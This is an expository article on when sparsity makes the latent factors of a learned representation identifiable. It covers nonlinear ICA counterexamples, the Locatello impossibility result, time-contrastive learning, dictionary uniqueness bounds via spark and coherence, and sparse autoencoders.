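# Sparsity as a condition for identifying latent features in representation learning

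## What it means for hidden factors to be identifiable

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that turns raw data, such as images, gene measurements or text, into lists of numbers that describe what varies in the data. Many of its methods assume that the data arise from hidden quantities, called latent factors, which researchers would like a trained network to recover. For example, a photograph of a ball on a table contains millions of pixel values, but a handful of facts, such as the ball's position and colour, determine most of them. Latent factors are identifiable if the data contain enough information to recover them. For flexible models, this requires further assumptions. Sparsity, roughly the assumption that only a few things matter at a time, is one that can help.

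### The model and the definition

The usual set-up starts with a vector of latent factors z, drawn at random from some distribution. An unknown function f, the mixing function, converts the factors into the observation:

x = f(z)

*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) adds random noise to the right-hand side. In one of its examples, x lists a cell's gene expression levels, and each entry of z stands for a biological process. The learner sees only x and has to work out both z and f.

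Write θ for a full specification of the model, meaning a choice of f together with a distribution for z, and P_θ for the distribution of observations that θ produces. In the strict sense, which Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, take as their starting point, a model is identifiable if

P_θ = P_θ̃ implies θ = θ̃

for every pair θ and θ̃. Two different specifications never produce the same data distribution. The definition takes that distribution as known exactly, as if from infinite data, so collecting more samples of the same kind cannot repair a failure.

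Strict identifiability almost never holds. For any invertible function m, replacing the factors z with m(z) and replacing f with a function that first undoes m and then applies f leaves every observation unchanged. Moran and Aragam call m an indeterminacy transformation if the altered model still satisfies all the assumptions about f and the distribution of z. An identifiability theorem adds assumptions that rule out most of these transformations.

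In classical factor analysis, for example, f is a matrix B, and z follows a standard normal distribution, which rotation doesn't change. We can therefore rotate z and undo the rotation in B without changing the distribution of x, so infinitely many matrices fit equally well. But if B has zeros in a suitable pattern, a rotation will generally replace some of these zeros with nonzero values. If we have good reason to assume the zeros, we can rule out the rotated matrices that lack them.

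Some ambiguity about the latent factors always remains, so the working definition allows for it. A model's latent factors are identifiable up to a class of transformations if any two specifications with the same data distribution have latent factors that differ only by a transformation in that class. Identifiability theorems can differ greatly in strength because they allow different classes.

### How much scrambling remains

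Consider images of a single object with horizontal position p and colour c, where c is a number on a scale from red to blue.

The weakest guarantee recovers the factors only up to an arbitrary invertible map. For position p and colour c, a network might then return u = p + c³ and v = c + u². Both factors can be recovered from u and v together, since c = v − u² and p = u − c³, but neither number alone determines the position or the colour. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that assuming position and colour are independent does not rule out such scrambling when f is a general nonlinear function.

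Linear identifiability is better. For an object with position p and colour c, the learned code might be (2p + c, p + 2c). An analyst with some labelled examples can recover colour by linear regression, which doubles the second number, subtracts the first and divides by three. But both coordinates depend on both factors, so increasing the first coordinate to move the object will also change its colour.

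Suppose the object has a vertical position q as well as a horizontal position p. If the factors are identified only in blocks, the network may mix p and q in two of its coordinates, as long as colour has its own coordinate and doesn't affect those two. One can then edit colour without moving the object, but moving the object sideways may also move it vertically.

The strongest guarantee in common use is permutation identifiability, also called disentanglement. It means that each learned coordinate is an invertible function of exactly one factor. If the original factors are c and p, the learned coordinates (−c, p³) qualify. The order and units of the coordinates remain undetermined, but few people consider this a problem, because the data give no basis for measuring position from left to right instead of from right to left. Some stronger theorems leave only order and scale undetermined, which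 would allow (−c, 2p) but exclude p³.

These classes are not perfectly nested. A linear theorem excludes the code (−c, p³), which is not a linear function of position and colour, but permits (2p + c, p + 2c), which is more confusing because each coordinate mixes the two. The classes are ranked by how much one can learn from a single coordinate, because that is what matters when interpreting it.

It can also be unclear which factors are the "true" ones. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) describes a circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so only two of the four vary freely. A network that recovers all four and one that recovers only temperature and current both describe the circuit correctly, at different levels of detail. The learned representation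 alone does not determine which level is appropriate.

### Three conditions that share the name "sparsity"

A sparse code is a vector z with only a few nonzero entries for each input. For example, a sentence about rain in Paris involves very few of the subjects a language model can handle. Sparsity is a condition on the distribution of the latent factors.

Structural sparsity requires the mixing function to make each observed variable depend on only a few factors. In the gene example, Moran and Aragam express this with a mask for each gene, a vector of zeros and ones in which the zeros remove the processes that don't affect that gene. All the processes may still be active in every cell. The pattern of the masks matters as well as the number of zeros, because it has to distinguish each factor from the others. One pattern that does this gives every factor an "anchor feature", an observed variable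 that depends only on that factor.

Mechanism sparsity concerns what acts on the factors themselves. Lachapelle and colleagues illustrate it with a video of a tree, a remote-controlled robot and a ball, where the latent factors are the three horizontal positions. Each position has few causes: the remote control acts directly only on the robot, the robot and the tree can deflect the ball, and nothing moves the tree.

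The video also shows how much these conditions differ. All three positions are generally nonzero in every frame, so the code is not sparse. If the robot and the ball can move anywhere in the scene, many pixels will depend on several positions, so structural sparsity may fail too. A theorem that relies on one of the three conditions therefore guarantees nothing when only another holds, even if both papers have "sparsity" in their titles.

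### Agreement between runs, agreement with the truth, and training

A model is statistically identifiable if independently trained copies that reach the lowest possible loss on the same data distribution learn the same representation, up to a stated class of transformations. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) write this as ‖r − h(r′)‖ ≤ ε, where r and r′ are any two such representations, h is some transformation in the class and ε is a tolerance for small mismatches.

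Structural identifiability requires every such copy to match the factors that generated the data. The condition becomes ‖h(r) − u‖ ≤ ε, where u stands for the true factors, so it assumes that these factors exist.

Apart from technical conditions, structural identifiability implies the statistical kind, and the reverse fails because copies can agree on something other than the truth. Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variance, is a familiar case. It gives well-defined axes that, as Moran and Aragam remark, often have no clear interpretation. (They use "statistical identifiability" in another sense, for recovery of f and the factor distribution as opposed to the causal graph among the factors.)

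Identifiability, in either form, is a property of perfect solutions and does not depend on how a model is trained. Learnability means that a particular training procedure, with finite data and computing power, reaches one of those solutions. Gradient descent can end at a poor solution even when the problem has a unique good one.

### Dictionaries, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The same questions arise inside a trained network. The observation is now an activation vector h, the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input, and the hope is to explain it as a sum of a few meaningful parts. A dictionary is a matrix D whose columns, called atoms, serve as the parts:

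h ≈ Dz, with few nonzero entries in z.

Although the mixing function is now linear, researchers usually want more atoms than h has dimensions, and then infinitely many codes z give the same h. Requiring z to be sparse is the only way to single out one of them, and it works only when the atoms are sufficiently different from one another. The ambiguity grows when the dictionary is also unknown. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that many pairs of dictionary and codes can reconstruct the same data.

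The reason for wanting so many atoms is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in very small networks. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), slightly adapted, their network squeezes a feature vector z into fewer dimensions and then tries to read it back:

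h = Wz,  z′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the case of three colours in two dimensions, which is small enough to work through by hand. Draw red, green and blue as arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart, and set b to zero. The dot product of any two different arrows is −½. If only red is present, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. If red and green are both present, each reads ½, half its proper strength. If all three are present the arrows cancel, and h is the same as if there were no colour at all.

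A network can represent more features than it has dimensions as long as the features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks did this as the inputs became sparser. They took this as a sign that larger networks may do the same, but they did not observe it there.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that people train to undo superposition. It has one wide hidden layer, whose values are the code:

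z = σ(Wₑh + bₑ),  ĥ = Dz + b′

Here Wₑ and bₑ are the weights and offsets of the encoder, σ is a function that sets many entries to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ from the atoms in D and an offset b′. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the standard loss, which in this notation is

L = E[ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

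with E the average over a large collection of activations. The squared term penalises bad reconstruction. The other term, the sum of the absolute values in the code multiplied by a constant λ, penalises heavy use of the atoms. Counting the nonzero entries would be more direct, but the count has zero slope almost everywhere and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The substitute has a loophole: the SAE can halve every entry of z, double the length of every atom, and lower its loss without becoming any sparser. Designers typically close it by fixing the length of each atom at one, which also settles the scale of each factor by convention. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of the code; Barez and colleagues report that k commonly lies between 32 and 150.

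Older dictionary-learning methods solve a separate optimisation problem to find the code for each input. An SAE uses one matrix multiplication followed by σ, which is why it scales to billions of words of text. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, suspect that such a simple encoder cannot learn the codes the older methods find, and theorems about those methods do not automatically apply to SAEs. The SAE loss also encourages sparsity only in the code. It does not favour atoms that affect only a few coordinates of h, or features that have few causes.

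### Scoring recovery

When experimenters generate the data themselves they know the true factors and can measure how well a network has recovered them. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, which Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka introduced to this field in 2016. One correlates every true factor with every learned coordinate, pairs them off one to one so that the total absolute correlation is as large as possible, and averages over the pairs. As *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) writes it, in slightly different symbols,

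MCC = max over π of (1/d) Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, ẑ_π(j))|

where d is the number of factors, ẑ is the learned code and π runs over all possible pairings. A score of 1 means a perfect match up to order, sign and scale. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, also apply the score to pairs of trained models, where it measures agreement between runs and requires no knowledge of the truth.

Scores below 1 are hard to interpret because a code that mixes the factors can score the same as one that separates them. If position p and colour c are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the linearly mixed code (2p + c, p + 2c) scores 0.89. The code (−c, p³) separates the factors completely but also scores 0.89, because ordinary correlation measures only linear relations. Correlating ranks instead of values raises the separated code's score to 1. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear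 Independent Representations* (2024) instead fits a small network to each pair to make the relation linear before computing the correlation.

Correlation between factors can also inflate MCC. If position and colour have a correlation of 0.9, the mixed code's score rises to 0.99, though the code is exactly as mixed as before. Joshi and colleagues derive this effect more generally. They also find that MCC is inflated when there are many learned coordinates and few samples, because some coordinate will match each factor by luck. In one of their tests, with half as many coordinates as samples, pure noise scored 0.83. An SAE with tens of thousands of latent values is exposed to this error. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random code next to the real one. Many papers also report R², the share of variance in the true factors that a regression on the whole learned code explains.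 It equals 1 for the mixed code above, so it tests only for linear identifiability.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true factors to correlate with the recovered ones. An analyst trains a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, finds an atom that responds to, say, mentions of legal contracts, and reports that the model has a feature for legal contracts. That inference is justified only if the activations were built from sparse features, those features are identifiable from the activations, training found the right solution, and the model itself uses the features.

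## Why independence alone does not identify factors after nonlinear mixing (1994 to 2020)

Before sparse autoencoders, researchers tried to recover latent factors by assuming the factors were statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. This works well when the mixing function is linear, but if it can be any smooth invertible function, infinitely many incorrect solutions also have independent factors.

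### Linear mixtures and the Gaussian exception

Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, so x = Az, where z holds the voices (the factors) and the matrix A holds the weights. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for a matrix that turns the recordings into independent signals. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presented ICA as an extension of principal component analysis, which only makes its components uncorrelated. According to *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022), Comon's theorem is that ICA recovers the factors up to order and scale if at most one of them has a Gaussian distribution.

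If an object's position p and colour c are independent and uniformly distributed, with equal variance, they fill a square when plotted against each other. After we remove all correlation from a linear mixture of p and c and give each coordinate the same variance, only an unknown rotation or reflection remains. A 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, whose coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because a point near the left or right corner must have a vertical coordinate close to zero. The coordinates are independent only when the square's sides are parallel to the axes, which leaves only the order and signs of the factors undetermined.

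Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, turn this into an algorithm by measuring how far a signal is from Gaussian. One such measure is kurtosis, which for a signal y with mean zero is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])²

Kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian signal. If we scale p and c to have mean zero and variance one, and combine them as y = ap + bc with a² + b² = 1, then

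kurt(y) = a⁴ kurt(p) + b⁴ kurt(c)

If p and c are independent uniform variables, each has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, but an equal mixture of the two has an excess kurtosis of only −0.6. Among all linear mixtures y of p and c, the absolute value is largest when y is p or c alone, so an algorithm can find the factors by looking for the least Gaussian directions.

If p and c are both Gaussian, every direction has a kurtosis of zero. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that no other statistic would help either, because the cloud of points is round and, as in factor analysis, looks the same after any rotation. If only one factor is Gaussian, ICA can still recover all the factors, because there is no other Gaussian factor for it to mix with. If several are Gaussian, ICA still recovers the non-Gaussian factors but leaves the Gaussian ones mixed with one another.

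Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, trace the general result to a theorem from the 1950s. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, any variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. It follows that two independent signals returned by ICA cannot share factors under Comon's condition, which allows only one Gaussian factor. If they shared any, they would have to share at least two, because sums that share exactly one factor are correlated, and all the shared factors would be Gaussian.

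### The Darmois construction

This argument applies only to weighted sums. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), the conference version of their 1999 paper, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed how to construct families of false solutions when the mixing function is unrestricted. Georges Darmois had found a way to construct such solutions in 1952, according to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023).

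His construction takes two observed variables, x₁ and x₂, and produces two independent ones. The first step applies the distribution function of x₁:

u₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁)

This replaces each value of x₁ with its rank, expressed as a fraction. A value larger than 30% of the others becomes 0.3, so u₁ is uniform between 0 and 1. The second step ranks x₂ only among observations that have the same x₁:

u₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

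Whatever the value of x₁, u₂ is again uniform between 0 and 1, so u₂ is independent of x₁. Since u₁ depends only on x₁, u₁ and u₂ are also independent. We can reverse both steps, first finding x₁ from u₁ and then x₂ from u₂ and x₁. An invertible function therefore converts u into x, and u meets every requirement for a solution of nonlinear ICA. With more than two variables, we rank each variable given all the earlier ones.

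But u₁ is just a rescaled version of x₁. In the microphone example, it is a distorted recording of both voices. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this result absurd because it lets us treat any observed variable as an independent component. Starting with x₂ instead generally gives a different, equally acceptable answer.

A case with simple formulas shows how the factors become mixed. Let p and c be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let two sensors measure x₁ = p + c and x₂ = c. Whenever p + c is at most 1, the construction gives

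u₁ = (p + c)²/2,  u₂ = c/(p + c)

and a similar pair of formulas covers the remaining cases. An object with p = 0.2 and c = 0.4 has the code (0.18, 0.67). If we move it to p = 0.6 without changing its colour, the code becomes (0.5, 0.4). Both coordinates change, although only the position did.

The sensors in this example mix the factors linearly, and the factors are not Gaussian, so linear ICA would have recovered p and c. Recovery fails because we no longer assume that the mixing is linear. Assuming particular non-Gaussian distributions for the factors doesn't help, because we can stretch each coordinate of u separately to match those distributions. In this example no stretching is needed, since u₁ and u₂ already have the same uniform distributions as p and c.

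### Rotating the factors in disguise

*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes a second general way to build false solutions. It starts from the true factors and scrambles them without changing their joint distribution. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) gives a version that brings back the rotation from the linear case:

1. Apply each factor's own distribution function, which makes every factor uniform.
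2. Apply the inverse distribution function of the standard normal, which makes every factor Gaussian.
3. Rotate the resulting vector, which leaves its distribution unchanged.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which returns each coordinate to its original distribution.

The whole procedure, m, turns the factors z into scrambled factors m(z) with the same distribution. This makes m an indeterminacy transformation, meaning that the data cannot rule it out. Every rotation angle gives another false solution, except the few that only reorder or flip the factors.

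For example, let p and c again be uniform between 0 and 1, and rotate by 45 degrees. Step 2 maps an object with p = 0.5 and c = 0.5 to (0, 0), which the rotation leaves unchanged, so its code remains (0.5, 0.5). If we change only the object's colour, to c = 0.84, step 2 gives approximately (0, 1). The rotation turns this into (−0.71, 0.71), and the final code is (0.24, 0.76). Changing only the colour has changed both coordinates, even though the codes have the same distribution as the true factors.

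It would therefore not help to know the exact distribution of the factors in advance. Nor does it matter that the factors are independent. *Independent mechanism analysis* notes that when observations are independent draws from one distribution, no fixed assumption about the distribution of the factors is enough. Darmois's method can turn any smooth distribution into a uniform one, where we can scramble the factors and then reverse the process. This applies, for instance, to the Laplace distribution, a common model for factors that are usually close to zero. (It does not directly apply to codes with many exact zeros, which have no density.)

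### Disentanglement without labels

Despite these results, many machine-learning researchers in the 2010s trained networks to separate the factors behind images without labels. Most used variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's encoder converts an image into a normal distribution over codes, and its decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that distribution. A penalty pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution, whose coordinates are independent. Variants such as β-VAE strengthen this penalty or add others that discourage dependence between coordinates.

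Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved an impossibility theorem aimed at this work. For any two or more independent factors z with a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions m such that m(z) has the same distribution as z and

∂mᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j

almost everywhere. In other words, every new coordinate depends on every original factor. The proof follows the four steps above but replaces the rotation with a reflection that has no zeros in its matrix. With two factors, for example, the rows of the matrix can be (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8).

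Suppose a method recovers z perfectly from a set of images. The same images could have been generated from different true factors, m(z), in which case the method's output would be completely entangled. Its output depends only on the images, so it must fail in at least one of the two cases. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement requires assumptions about both the model and the data. They leave open whether it can work in practice, because real data may have structure that rules out most of the alternatives.

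Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods by training six kinds of VAE, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, on each of seven image data sets with known factors. All 12,600 models had the same architecture and ten latent coordinates. The researchers then scored each model with several measures of disentanglement. The kind of VAE explained 37% of the variation in the scores on average, and the kind of VAE and the penalty strength together explained 59%. They attributed the remaining 41% to the random seed, which could make a model with a poor penalty strength score higher than one with a good penalty strength.

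They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels, because reconstruction error and the other label-free quantities did not consistently predict disentanglement. Choosing settings on a labelled data set and reusing them elsewhere helped little. Settings chosen with labels did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials when the data set and the measure stayed the same. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set and to 54.9% when the measure changed as well.

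The penalties generally reduced the dependence between coordinates in codes drawn at random from the encoder's distribution. But researchers normally use the mean of that distribution as the representation, and for most methods the mean's coordinates became more dependent as the penalty grew.

These results fit the theorem but don't confirm it. Scores could vary between seeds because many solutions fit the data equally well, or because some training runs stop at worse solutions. The experiment also used mostly artificial images and a single architecture. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer journal version, adds that measures of disentanglement do not always agree, so the ranking of the models depends partly on the measure. Still, the experiment shows that a practitioner without labels had little reason to trust any particular run.

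### Using a label or the time of observation

Both constructions of false solutions preserve one fixed distribution. If the distribution of the factors changes with something we can observe, a false solution has to work for every version of the distribution at once, which is much harder. This observed quantity, called an auxiliary variable and written u, can be a time stamp, a class label or the environment in which someone collected the data. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) gives the usual assumption, which is that the factors are independent once we know u:

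log p(z | u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ, u)

Here each qᵢ is a function of one factor and the auxiliary variable.

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, used time. They cut a series of observations into segments and assumed that the distribution of each factor stays the same within a segment but changes between segments. In the simplest form of their model, the density of factor i in segment τ is

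log p_τ(zᵢ) = λᵢ(τ) q(zᵢ) − log Zᵢ(τ)

where q is a fixed function, λᵢ(τ) controls how the factor behaves in that segment, and Zᵢ(τ) makes the total probability equal one. For a Gaussian factor with mean zero, q(z) is −z²/2 and λ is one divided by the variance.

Their method, time-contrastive learning, trains a network to guess which segment each observation came from. The network computes a list of features h(x), with as many entries as there are factors, and its last layer gives each segment a score w_τᵀh(x) + b_τ. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and segments of equal length, these scores, measured relative to the first segment, approach

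log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x)

The density of x depends on the density of the factors and on how much the mixing function stretches or compresses space near x. The mixing function is the same in every segment, so the stretching cancels when we subtract. That leaves

w_τᵀh(x) + b_τ = Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(zᵢ) + k_τ

where k_τ depends only on the segment. The left side is a weighted sum of learned features, and the right side is a weighted sum of transformed factors.

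Each segment supplies one such equation. Put the differences λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1) into a matrix L with a row for each segment and a column for each factor. If no column of L is a linear combination of the others, we can solve the equations and obtain

q(z) = A h(x) + d

for some invertible matrix A and constant vector d, where q acts on each factor separately. This requirement on L is the sufficient-variability condition. For n factors it demands at least n + 1 segments, because the first row of L is zero.

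The factors must also change in different ways. Take two Gaussian factors and three segments. If the values of λ are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), the nonzero rows of L are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the condition holds. If the values are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the nonzero rows are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the condition fails. The two factors then have equal variance in every segment, so each segment forms a round cloud, and adding more segments like these cannot reveal a rotation.

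### Why a linear map remains

The classifier uses the features only through weighted sums. We could replace the feature vector h with Mh, for any invertible matrix M, and adjust the weights of the last layer to compensate. Every score would stay the same, so training does not favor either version. If p and c are suitable features for the classifier, then 2p + c and p + 2c are equally suitable. Any classifier or language model whose last step is a weighted sum has the same ambiguity.

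Hyvärinen and Morioka removed the remaining linear mixing by running linear ICA on the learned features. Their assumptions make the transformed factors q(zᵢ) independent and non-Gaussian, so Comon's theorem applies. The function q typically discards the sign of a factor, as squaring does. They proved that the sign can be restored if q always rises or always falls with the size of the factor, but warned that the method in the proof may be very difficult to carry out. In this case the result is permutation identifiability.

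The last step relies on independence again, so the Gaussian exception still applies. Suppose the auxiliary variable u shifts the means of several Gaussian factors, while each variance stays at one. The subtraction above still recovers the factors up to a linear map. But if we rotate the factors, the new ones are also Gaussian and independent given u, and their means also shift with u. They satisfy the sufficient-variability condition whenever the original factors do. We therefore cannot use conditional independence to distinguish the two sets, however many values of u we observe.

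*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) brought this line of work to VAEs, whose factors are not identifiable in general. Its model allows noise and more observed variables than factors, and researchers can fit it by approximately maximising the likelihood of the data instead of training a classifier on segments. They still need an auxiliary variable, and *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA with Unconditional Priors* points out that many data sets don't have one. That paper restricts the mixing function instead, for example by requiring small changes in different factors to move the observation in perpendicular directions.

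With a suitable auxiliary variable, researchers could therefore undo the nonlinear part of the mixing. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) notes that the remaining linear map could still leave the factors entangled. Linear ICA could remove this map only when the factors were independent and not Gaussian, but many factors of interest depend on one another. For example, when a robot pushes a ball, the ball's position depends on the robot's. For such factors, researchers needed another reason to prefer the code (p, c) to (2p + c, p + 2c). Sparsity was a candidate because moving the object changes one coordinate of the first code but both coordinates of the second.

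## Why sparse codes make a linear dictionary unique (1996 to 2019)

Sparsity is easiest to study when the mixing is linear, as in the dictionary model x = Dz. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, applied this model to photographs. They looked for a dictionary D, and a code z for each image patch x, that make the following cost as small as possible on average:

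‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ S(zᵢ)

The function S, for example |z| or log(1 + z²), lowers the loss for codes whose magnitude is concentrated in a few entries. With S(z) = |z|, the objective is essentially the SAE loss, except that Olshausen and Field optimised each code separately instead of using an encoder.

Olshausen and Field first tested the method on artificial images made from known atoms. Each image was a sparse sum of single pixels, gratings, or small wave-like patterns called Gabor functions. The method recovered the atoms in all three cases, even though the Gabor functions were not at right angles to one another. They then trained 192 atoms on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery. Most of the atoms came to resemble short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that excite certain cells in the visual cortex. Principal component analysis had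 produced patterns that spread across the whole patch. They explained that it is suited to data with a Gaussian distribution, which natural images don't have.

But nobody knows the true atoms of a photograph, so the edges might be only one of many good answers. An image might have several equally sparse codes even when the dictionary is known, and if the dictionary is unknown, a different set of atoms might also give equally sparse codes for every image. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) studied dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. The atoms in such a dictionary cannot all be linearly independent, and both problems become harder to rule out.

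### Is the code unique when the dictionary is known?

Suppose the dictionary has m atoms in n dimensions, with m larger than n, and call a code k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. Whether such codes are unique depends on the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. For example, the red, green and blue arrows used earlier to illustrate superposition are 120 degrees apart. Any two are linearly independent, but all three add to zero, so the spark is 3.

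*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a short proof that k-sparse codes are unique if the spark of the dictionary D is greater than 2k. Suppose z and z′ are k-sparse codes for the same signal, so that Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If z − z′ were not zero, those entries would be the weights of a linear dependence among at most 2k atoms. This is impossible when the spark is greater than 2k, so z = z′.

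We cannot weaken the condition if we want every k-sparse code to be unique. When 2k or fewer atoms are dependent, some weighted sum of them is zero. Candes and Tao (2004) observe in *Decoding by Linear Programming* that we can then move half of the terms to the other side and get two codes for the same signal. With the three arrows, red + green + blue = 0 becomes red + green = −blue. A signal with one active colour has only one 1-sparse code, but a signal with two active colours can have another code that is as sparse or sparser.

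The spark cannot exceed n + 1, because any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are linearly dependent. If the entries of D are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, the spark equals n + 1 with probability one, so every code with up to n/2 active atoms is unique. But computing the spark of a particular dictionary means searching through sets of atoms, which soon become too numerous to check.

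Mutual coherence, written μ, is much easier to compute, since it is just the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, showed that k-sparse codes are unique if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

To see why, scale the atoms to length one and suppose that p of them are dependent:

c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_p d_p = 0

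We can number the terms so that c₁ is the largest weight in absolute value. When we take the dot product of the equation with d₁, the first term becomes c₁, and the other p − 1 terms have to cancel it. Each of those terms is the product of a weight and a cosine, with absolute values of at most |c₁| and μ. This gives |c₁| ≤ (p − 1)μ|c₁|, so p is at least 1 + 1/μ, and so is the spark. The bound on k then follows from the spark theorem. For the three arrows, μ is ½, so the bound requires k < 1.5, which agrees with the result from the spark.

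A code within the coherence bound is also practical to find, even when the dictionary is too large to try every combination of atoms. Bruckstein and colleagues prove that such a code has the smallest sum of absolute values of any code for the same signal, so linear programming will find it. A simple method that adds one atom at a time will also find it. The linear programming result gives some justification for penalising ‖z‖₁ in an SAE, although the proof assumes that the dictionary is already known.

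A unique code is of little use if a small error in the signal can change it completely. The restricted isometry property, which Candes and Tao introduced, deals with this. For each s, let δₛ be the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖c‖²

holds for every s-sparse vector c. If δₛ is small, the dictionary nearly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. Candes and Tao show that k-sparse codes are unique when δ₂ₖ < 1. The difference between two codes for one signal is 2k-sparse and D turns it into zero, so the left-hand inequality forces its length to be zero too. If the signals are only close to each other, the same inequality gives

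‖z − z′‖ ≤ ‖Dz − Dz′‖ / √(1 − δ₂ₖ)

For the three arrows and k = 1, δ₂ₖ is 0.5, so the codes differ by at most 1.41 times as much as the signals. If δ₂ₖ were 0.9999, the codes could still be unique, but the inequality would allow them to differ by 100 times as much. (Later work on SAEs relies on an approximate version of this property.)

### Fifteen active atoms or 384

One example is a dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 language model. The figures for this example follow from the formulas by simple arithmetic, and none of these researchers reported them.

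With so many atoms in so few dimensions, some of them must overlap. A lower limit known as the Welch bound gives the least possible coherence:

μ ≥ √[(m − n)/(n(m − 1))] = √[3,328/(768 × 4,095)] ≈ 0.033

Even if the atoms reach this limit, the coherence bound requires k to be less than about 15.9, so it guarantees unique codes for at most 15 active atoms. Most dictionaries have higher coherence. Among the more than eight million pairs formed by 4,096 random directions, the closest would have a cosine of about 0.19, which lowers the guarantee to about three active atoms. Yet a random dictionary of this size has a spark of 769 with probability one, so its codes are unique for up to 384 active atoms.

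TopK autoencoders commonly keep 32 to 150 entries, which is too many for the coherence bound but well within the limit for a random dictionary.

The coherence bound is so low because it uses only the largest overlap between any two atoms. It therefore covers the worst case, in which every overlap is that large and the signs make them all add up. In a random dictionary, most overlaps are smaller, and positive and negative ones largely cancel.

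Some orderly dictionaries come close to this worst case. In four dimensions, let the dictionary contain the four coordinate vectors, or "spikes", and four waves, including ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and ½(1, −1, 1, −1). These two waves add up to (1, 0, 1, 0), which is also the sum of the first and third spikes, so this signal has two codes with two active atoms each. With a random dictionary of eight atoms in four dimensions, a signal would have at most one such code.

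The same thing happens in 784 dimensions, where 28 evenly spaced spikes add up to the same signal as 28 waves, so codes with 28 active atoms are not always unique. For a random dictionary the limit would be 392 active atoms. Elad and Bruckstein (2002), in *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases*, studied dictionaries that combine two sets of perpendicular atoms like these. Candes and Tao summarise this line of work as a guarantee for up to 0.914√n active atoms in the most favourable case, which is 25 atoms in 784 dimensions, just short of the 28 at which uniqueness can fail.

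A random dictionary avoids such coincidences because small changes to its vectors easily break an exact linear dependence. For example, if three vectors in three-dimensional space lie in one plane, almost any small change to them makes them linearly independent. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, use this kind of argument to show that almost every dictionary with at least 2k dimensions gives unique k-sparse codes.

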